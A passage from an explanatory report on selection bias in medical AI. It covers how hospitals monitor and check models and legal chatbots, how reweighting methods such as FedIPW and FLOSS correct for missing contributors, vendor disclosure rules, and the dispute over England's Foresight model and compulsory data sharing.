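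Override rates reflect only the cases that staff look at. The rural hospital's model does most harm to patients with low scores, who get no phone call and trigger no alert that staff could override. A more useful routine would be to list every readmitted patient who had a low score and look for what they have in common.

Outcomes take time to observe (a month for readmissions, a year for deaths within a year), and using the model can change them. Suppose the model predicts 30 readmissions among 100 flagged patients and the nurse's calls prevent 10 of them. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions is then 0.67, which makes the model appear to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital lowered the scores to match, some patients would drop below the threshold and lose the calls that were keeping them at home. Patients below the threshold get no calls, so their outcomes still show their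 risk under ordinary care, and the hospital can keep checking them as it did in the silent trial.

Little is known about how often hospitals do any of this well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many studies call for clear ownership, reporting and rules for retiring models, but few show how organizations monitor or retire models in practice.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy before any outcomes are known. The simplest assumes that the predicted risks are correct. Suppose the 100 patients flagged in the silent trial had an average predicted risk of 30 percent, and the other 500 had an average of 10 percent. The method then estimates that 30 flagged patients and 50 others will be readmitted, so the model has flagged 30/80, or 38 percent, of the patients who will be readmitted.

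Another method uses the contributors' data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. It then estimates the model's accuracy at the new hospital as the share of predictions there that are above the same threshold.

Both methods can work well when the new hospital has a different mix of patients, but patients with the same record have the same risk there as at the hospitals that contributed data. For example, they would detect that predictions will be less accurate at a hospital with more borderline patients.

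Methods that estimate errors from records alone fail at the rural hospital because patients with the same record have a different risk there. Suppose 31 flagged patients and 74 unflagged patients were readmitted. The model caught 31 of 105 readmissions, or 30 percent, and missed 74, compared with the estimated 50. A better formula wouldn't help, because these methods, like the classifier that compares contributors with non-contributors, can't detect different outcomes for identical records. They can give early warning that the patients have changed, but a hospital unlike the contributors needs outcome data to find out whether the model suits it.

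### Checks for a legal aid office

A legal aid office can test a chatbot on questions its own lawyers have already answered. If the chatbot gets six of 60 wrong, its error rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 20 percent. The office should include plenty of questions on state and city rules, since a test mostly on national law could miss the kind of error that chatbots made about Sydney tenancies.

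Lawyers also have to read the law that the chatbot cites. In one example from Curran and colleagues, a model was asked about a defendant who misses court in Sydney. It cited a real section of a statute, but that section lets offenders challenge the information behind a revoked parole order. Even qualified lawyers can disagree about whether a summary is accurate. On the 201 answers that both of the study's lawyers assessed, their agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

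Software can detect some of these errors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) tested AI models on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. With search access to legal databases and the web, GPT-5, since superseded, caught every invented case and 84 percent of the real cases cited for claims they did not support, but only 18.2 percent of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so restricted access to legal records limits checking as well as training. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers most of the country's court opinions but did not allow automated agents to use it.

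An office could ask its chatbot each question several times and start by checking the answers that vary. Curran and colleagues counted how many of the ten responses to each question matched the most common one word for word. The more often a response was repeated, the less likely it was to contain a hallucination, and the correlation was strong. A model that has confused one state's law with another's might still give the same wrong answer every time, so the office should also check a random sample of the consistent answers.

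### Which hospitals check their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report checking at least some of them on local data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82 percent had checked a model for accuracy, 74 percent had checked one for bias and 79 percent had monitored one after launch. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, with 71 percent checking for accuracy, 57 percent checking for bias and 58 percent monitoring after launch. In 2023, 63 percent had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias.

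The table gives the 2024 figures by type of hospital. The middle columns show hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The last column, calculated from the survey, is the share of all hospitals of each type that used predictive AI but did not report checking most of it for accuracy.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Users that checked accuracy | Users that checked bias | Used it without checking most models' accuracy |
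|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 22% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 20% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 21% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 21% |
| Market-leading record software | 90% | 80% | 64% | 18% |
| Other record software | 50% | 52% | 45% | 24% |

Independent, rural and critical access hospitals were less likely to check the models they used. But they were also less likely to use any, so the share running mostly unchecked models was about a fifth in every group. The shares may not stay this close if small hospitals adopt models faster than they learn to check them.

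An analysis of the 2023 survey found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to evaluate models.

The types of hospital that are scarce in training data tend to be the ones that check their models least. The clearest link is record software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) identifies Epic as the market leader. Hospitals that use other record software can't contribute to Epic's Cosmos dataset, and only 52 percent of those with predictive models checked most of the models for accuracy, compared with 80 percent of Epic's customers. But the survey didn't ask whether hospitals had contributed data to any model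 or refused to, so it can't show whether those that contributed nothing check their models less than those that contributed.

The true gap between types of hospital could be larger than the table suggests. The survey asked about evaluation on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes even if its parent organization had tested the model only in the city. The survey also has selection bias. About half the hospitals responded in 2024, and Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Both studies gave extra weight to under-represented types of hospital, but this corrects the figures only if the small hospitals that responded resemble those that did not.

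Hospitals also have more to check each year. Richwine and colleagues report that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the year before. They used it most often to draft notes from recordings of patients' visits. These tools don't predict risk, so a hospital can't check them by comparing expected with observed events and has to read samples of the notes instead.

### What vendors must disclose

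American hospitals are about to lose their main right to information about training data. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool the software offers, including descriptions of the training and test data, the intended patients, the known risks and the validation results. In October 2026, the health department's technology office finalized a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement from 28 December, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks.

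Nonalgorithmic reports the office's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the information, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

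The FDA does not review many of the decision-support tools in health record software. For AI tools that count as medical devices, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended that makers describe their training data and report performance by patient group, but FDA guidance is not binding.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is stricter. Makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, must consider where and in what setting a system is meant to be used when they choose its training data. Their instructions to users must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, describe the training data. That version of the Act set August 2027 as the start date of these duties for medical devices.

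From 28 December, an American hospital that wants such information will generally have to ask for it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring details of the training data, validation and monitoring plan at purchase and with every update. The rural hospital could ask how many of the training hospitals were small and rural, and how the model performed at each hospital the developer held out for testing. It could also ask for the right to run a silent trial before paying in full. An independent rural hospital may not have the lawyers and data scientists that a large hospital system has to negotiate these terms.

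## What can reduce the bias?

Developers can reduce selection bias by giving more weight to the kinds of institution that are scarce in the training data, and institutions that use a model can correct its bias with their own records. Neither method can fully replace missing data, so organizers and governments also try to change who contributes by recruiting, paying or compelling institutions.

### Weighting contributors by inclusion probability

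Inverse-probability weighting gives each contributor a weight of 1 divided by its inclusion probability. In the example of 100 hospitals, 90 percent of academic hospitals and 20 percent of community hospitals contributed data, so each academic contributor gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each community contributor gets 1/0.2, or 5. The 27 academic contributors then count as 30 hospitals and the 14 community contributors as 70, which matches the target population. A model trained on the weighted data predicts the true average risk of 17 percent, instead of 13.4 percent.

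A coordinator in federated learning has no records to weight, so it weights the updates. Morishita calls this method FedIPW. It divides each institution's update by its inclusion probability pᵢ, adds up the results and divides by N, the number of institutions in the whole target population:

combined update = (1/N) × Σ (updateᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the shared model starts by predicting 15 percent. Each academic hospital would lower that by 5 points after training on its own patients, and each community hospital would raise it by 5. A plain average of the 41 updates is (27 × −5 + 14 × 5)/41 = −1.6 points, so the prediction falls to 13.4 percent. FedIPW gives (27 × −5/0.9 + 14 × 5/0.2)/100 = +2 points, so the prediction rises to 17 percent.

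The coordinator usually has to estimate the inclusion probabilities. FedIPW estimates an institution's chance of enrolling and its chance of taking part in a given round separately, then multiplies them. The enrolment estimate uses only traits the institution had before it decided, such as its size or software. Morishita keeps the two estimates separate because a combined one could use later events to explain an earlier decision, such as using a server failure in March to explain why a hospital declined to join in January.

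Estimating the chance of enrolling requires knowing the same traits for institutions that never joined. Public lists may give a hospital's type and size, but often only totals are available. In that case, Morishita chooses weights for the contributors so that the weighted group matches the known totals, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. If national statistics show that 70 percent of hospitals are community hospitals and 35 percent are rural, the coordinator raises the weights of those contributors until they make up the same shares of the weighted group.

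Weighting cannot match some totals. If the target hospitals average 120 beds and the smallest contributor has 150, no weighting of the contributors can bring their average down to 120. Even when the totals can be matched, doing so removes the bias completely only if they capture everything about enrolment that affects the updates. Morishita considers this unlikely in practice and treats the fallback as a partial correction.

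Morishita tested both methods on synthetic data. FedIPW came close to a version that used the true inclusion probabilities, even when enrolment was highly selective. Matching accurate totals closed much of the gap left by correcting only for missed rounds, but the benefit shrank as the totals became less accurate, and the correction became unreliable when they were very inaccurate. The recorded traits determined who enrolled in these simulations, so the results show that the methods work when their main assumption holds, but not whether it holds for hospitals.

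Large weights also make the results noisier. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100²/(27 × 1.11² + 14 × 5²), or about 26, so the average from the 41 weighted hospitals is about as precise as one from 26 equally weighted hospitals. A developer could reduce the noise by capping the weights, but this would bring back some bias. With a cap of 2.5, the model would predict 15.4 percent.

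### When opting out depends on the data

An institution may stay out for reasons that its recorded traits don't reveal, such as the model working badly for its patients. Goetze and colleagues designed a system called FLOSS for this problem. It assumes that people's data affect their decision to opt out only through their satisfaction with the system. The coordinator can ask users how satisfied they are, but some don't respond, so it can't directly compare how often satisfied and dissatisfied users opt out.

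FLOSS relies on a "shadow variable", a trait that the coordinator knows for everyone. The trait must be related to satisfaction but have no separate effect on opting out. Goetze and colleagues suggest a device's processing power, which can affect the kind of data people process on it without affecting whether they share. In an invented example, 50 of 100 hospitals have new scanners, 50 have old ones, and the model works better on images from new scanners.

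| Scanners | All hospitals | Satisfied contributors | Dissatisfied contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 32 | 2 |
| Old | 50 | 16 | 6 |

Let each satisfied contributor stand for a hospitals and each dissatisfied one for b hospitals. If scanner age has no separate effect on joining, the same a and b apply to both rows:

- 32a + 2b = 50
- 16a + 6b = 50

The solution is a = 1.25 and b = 5, so 80 percent of satisfied hospitals and 20 percent of dissatisfied ones contributed. Only 8 of the 56 contributors (14 percent) are dissatisfied, but applying the weights gives 40 dissatisfied hospitals out of 100. FLOSS solves equations of this kind and uses the weights to set how often it picks each contributor for training.

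If hospitals with old scanners also stay out because those scanners can't export images, the equations may still have a plausible solution, but it will be wrong. Suitable shadow variables may be rare among hospitals, because equipment, staffing and software tend to affect both how well a model works and whether a hospital can share data.

Goetze and colleagues tested FLOSS only on simulated clients. As the number of clients grew, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained with no opt-outs. They call the results preliminary and plan tests on larger datasets in more realistic settings.

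### What weights can't correct

Whether weighting helps depends on how well the community hospitals that join represent those that don't. In each row of the table, the true risk is 10 percent at academic hospitals and averages 20 percent across all community hospitals, so the best single prediction is 17 percent.

| Community hospitals that join | Unweighted prediction | Reweighted prediction |
|---|---|---|
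| 14, with a 20% risk | 13.4% | 17% |
| 14, with a 14% risk | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| 14, with a 30% risk | 16.8% | 24% |
| None | 10% | 10% |

Even in the first row, the model overestimates the risk at academic hospitals by 7 points and underestimates it at community hospitals by 3. If doctors give extra monitoring to patients with a predicted risk above 15 percent, patients at community hospitals now get the monitoring they need, but patients at academic hospitals also get it without needing it. Adding hospital type to the records fixes this and makes the weights unnecessary.

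In the second row, the community hospitals that join have fewer complications than the rest. Reweighting moves the prediction in the right direction but leaves it 4.2 points too low. In the third row, the hospitals that join have more complications. The unweighted prediction was nearly right by luck, and reweighting makes it 7 points too high. Adding hospital type to the model wouldn't fix the prediction in either row, because the model would learn the wrong risk for community hospitals.

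Weighting cannot represent a kind of institution that never joins. In the earlier breakdown of the 100 hospitals, none of the 20 small rural hospitals that seldom book follow-up appointments contributed. Their inclusion probability is zero, so there are no updates from them to weight. The coordinator could give extra weight to other rural hospitals instead. But if patients without an appointment are usually healthy at those hospitals, the extra weight would strengthen the model's mistake about the 20 that never joined.

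### Correcting the model where it is used

A hospital can adjust a model with its own records, whether or not it contributed to the training data. The simplest method is recalibration, which changes the predicted risks but keeps the model's ranking of patients. Suppose 20 percent of a community hospital's patients with the example profile have complications, where the unweighted model predicted 13.4 percent. The observed odds are 0.25 and the predicted odds are 0.155, so the hospital multiplies the predicted odds by 1.62. If the same factor is right for its other patients, a predicted risk of 5 percent becomes about 8 percent, and a predicted risk of 40 percent becomes about 52 percent.

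A hospital may need few records to improve on a biased model. If it used the complication rate among its own n patients with this profile as its prediction, the expected squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8/n, or 1,600/n in squared percentage points. The unweighted model is off by 6.6 points, for a squared error of about 43, so the hospital's own rate is more accurate once it has about 37 such patients. The reweighted model is off by only 3 points, and the hospital would need about 178 patients to beat it. A hospital with 25 such patients a year would reach the first number in about 18 months and the second in about seven years. Reweighting is therefore most useful to the smallest hospitals, which take the longest to collect enough records of their own.

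Retraining goes further than recalibration by changing the model's parameters. Epic's second sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems that had fine-tuned it, but Epic had also changed the type of model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from local data. Burkhart and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital with far fewer than 3,000 patients to train on would do better to adapt a shared model than to build its own.

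Local retraining can also teach a model to miss the same cases the hospital misses. If the invented hospital that tested for heart damage only when patients had chest pain retrained a model on its records, the model would learn to miss heart damage in patients without chest pain, yet the hospital's own checks would show an improvement.

Someone at the hospital also has to collect the outcomes, fit the correction and repeat the work when practices change. Independent hospitals are among the least likely to check their models, and a hospital can't correct a model's error without measuring it.

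### Recruiting and paying contributors

Recruiting more hospitals of an underrepresented type reduces the need for large weights. If 14 more community hospitals joined, each community contributor's weight would fall from 5 to 2.5, and the weighted data would be as precise as data from about 48 equally weighted hospitals instead of 26. Recruiting the three missing academic hospitals would leave that number at about 26.

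CPRD recruited English general practices in poorer areas, and its patients then closely matched the national average for deprivation. This suggests that targeted recruitment can work. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection that began with scans from the COVID-19 pandemic, has compared its patients with US Census data as more institutions joined. Organizers can use such comparisons to decide which institutions to approach next.

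Payment can bring in institutions that would gain from a shared model but decline because the burden of taking part is greater than the gain. In the example from Donahue and Kleinberg's theory, two small hospitals each stayed out because the burden was equivalent to 0.6 and the gain was only 0.5. A payment worth slightly more than 0.1 to each would change both decisions.

The form of payment affects which institutions agree to contribute. Suppose every hospital must spend $20,000 to prepare its data. If a developer pays $1 per record, a hospital with 100,000 records makes $80,000 and a hospital with 5,000 records loses $15,000. Paying per record would therefore make the dominance of large hospitals worse. Covering the preparation costs would help small hospitals more.

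Organizers can also offer contributors a share of the benefits, as Epic does with its Cosmos tools, though willing hospitals that use other record software can't qualify. Payment is unlikely to persuade an institution that fears losing its patients' trust, and if an Indigenous community has refused as an exercise of its sovereignty, payment wouldn't address the reason for the refusal.

Congress could pass the June 2026 bill to make PACER free, and researchers would no longer need fee waivers to get U.S. federal court records.

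### Compulsory sharing in the European Union

From March 2029, the European Health Data Space will replace institution-level consent with a legal duty to share data, including for training and testing algorithms, although patients can still opt out.

The regulation exempts micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and low turnover, from this duty unless a member state decides otherwise. Some family doctors' practices may therefore remain exempt, and small institutions are already scarce in voluntary datasets. Developers also choose which data to request, and one that asks only a few large hospitals will get the same kind of skewed dataset as before.

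Patients' opt-outs leave some bias too. Its size follows from a simple identity:

error = share missing × (average risk of those missing − average risk of those included)

In the example of 100 hospitals, the non-contributors treat 59 percent of the patients with this profile, and those patients' average risk is 6.1 points higher, so the error is 3.6 points. If all 100 hospitals had to share their data, and the 5 percent of patients who opted out had a risk 10 points higher than the rest, the error would be 0.5 points. It would reach 3.6 points only if 36 percent of patients opted out. Requiring hospitals to share while letting patients opt out can therefore remove most of the bias in the average, provided that few patients object. If the objectors are concentrated in one community, the error for that community could still be large.

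### England's Foresight model

England came close to complete coverage with Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records of about 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed, according to the *Foresight AI case study* from NHS England, which oversees the country's health service. The data contained more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023 and stayed inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England. NHS England argued that population-wide data would let the model cover minority groups and rare diseases, which smaller datasets often leave out.

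Some of the data came from general practices, which had supplied it for COVID-19 research. In June 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known it was being used to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. They asked NHS England to stop the processing and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England said its controls were strict but paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

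The doctors' objection concerned institutions' consent as well as patients' expectations. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is the legal controller of its patients' records and decides what to share. According to ZME Science, patients who had declined to share their general practice records were left out, but the opt-out did not cover hospital visits or vaccination records. The site also reports that nobody can remove one person's record from a model after training.

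Most public information about the aftermath comes from medConfidential, a campaign group that opposes the project. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the Information Commissioner found that NHS England controlled the data and that Health Data Research UK, a research institute involved in the project, did not, which removed the basis of the complaint. The group disputes that finding, citing a preprint published in August 2026 in which the researchers tell people who want access to the data to contact the institute first. Whether the project broke the rules is still in dispute, and the investigation report does not appear to be public.

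According to the preprint, the researchers had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to evaluate their predictions. But the project remained paused, and they had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether training on nearly the whole population made the model more accurate for the groups that other datasets miss. medConfidential adds that the preprint doesn't list NHS England's best dataset on patients' ethnicity among its sources, which could make that comparison less reliable.

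According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the researchers have not submitted the project for approval since the pause. If so, the pause reflects the researchers' choices as well as the doctors' objections.

### What England did next

The government later opened the same COVID-19 data to other research, but only for patients who agree. When Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reported the plan that November, doctors' representatives were warning that reusing the data without asking patients could damage fragile trust. The health department replied that it would require explicit consent.

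Directions that took effect in February 2026 let NHS England share a patient's general practice data with an approved study if the patient has explicitly consented to that study, or if the law allows research on a patient who lacks the capacity to consent (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). The three projects seeking approval were UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. NHS England audited how they obtain consent, and a group that included the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners was satisfied with the results.

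In this scheme, a legal notice requires practices to provide the data, and because NHS England already holds it, they don't have to do anything. This removes the selection of practices but not of patients, since the data will cover only people who joined a research study. Gray argues that general practice records will help researchers avoid bias because some diagnoses and risk factors appear nowhere else. Health Data Research UK similarly says that researchers have often seen only the last stage of an illness, in hospital files. Both points concern how complete each person's history is, so a model trained on these data could still work poorly for people who don't volunteer.

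Practices must comply with a legal notice to make their data available through OpenSAFELY, a research platform that began during the pandemic, but researchers can't access the data until the practices approve, as Pulse reports. The records stay in the computer systems of the practices' software suppliers. This arrangement removes most technical obstacles to sharing and still lets a practice refuse. It could also produce a list of every eligible institution and whether it agreed, which most medical datasets lack. A developer could use such a list to estimate inclusion probabilities by region and size, and to find out whether the practices that refuse are unusual.

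Patients are also reacting to how the NHS handles data more generally. About 60,000 more people opted out of data sharing in four months, according to *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026). The minister, James Frith, blamed mistrust of Palantir, the American company building an NHS data platform, and did not attribute the rise to Foresight. The new opt-outs equal about 0.1 percent of the people in Foresight's data, too few to distort a national average much. The effect would be larger if the trend continued or if most of the people leaving came from a few groups.

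### Should institutions be able to refuse?

One argument for legally requiring institutions to contribute data is that the patients of those that refuse may be willing to share their records. A manager who fears embarrassment, or a department that regards the data as its own, decides for them. If the hospital then buys the model, its patients bear the errors. Weighting can't correct those errors when the refusing hospitals differ in unrecorded ways, and voluntary recruitment may never reach the hospitals that differ most. A legal duty also treats institutions alike, so a developer doesn't have to rely on those with the most staff and interest in research. Patients who object can still opt out.

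One reason to respect a practice's refusal to share records is that patients tell their doctors things in confidence. If patients expect their records to reach an AI developer whatever their doctor thinks, some may hold back information, which would make the records worse for both care and training. Practices are also legally accountable for their records and may know about risks to their patients that a national body overlooks. Removing identifiers doesn't fully protect patients, because a detailed medical history can sometimes identify a person without a name. The harm can also be hard to reverse once a model has learned from the records.

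Many institutions may refuse to share data when they doubt how others will use it, and researchers can lose the data they do collect if those doubts are ignored or promises are broken. medConfidential describes an example from outside AI training, a Scottish government survey of schoolchildren that covered health and sexual experiences. Half of Scotland's 32 councils withdrew over concerns about informed consent and anonymity. The other councils took part, and more than 130,000 pupils received the questions. Pupils were told on the survey form that nobody would share their answers, but an official body later advertised the data to outside researchers. After an outcry, the government and the researchers deleted the data.

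The argument for compulsion is weaker when the refusing institution won't use the model, since its patients then lose a possible benefit but aren't exposed to the model's errors. It is stronger when a government plans to use the model everywhere. If few patients opt out and they resemble the rest, compulsion removes most of the bias and still leaves each person a choice. If many opt out, or a community objects as a whole, the missing patients may create new gaps in place of those left by institutions. An individual opt-out also doesn't protect a Tribe's collective right to decide. England may soon have to weigh these points again, because a Health Bill proposed in May 2026 would create a single record for each patient. Ali, a trainee general practitioner, argues that the bill would shift control of patients' records from clinicians to politicians.
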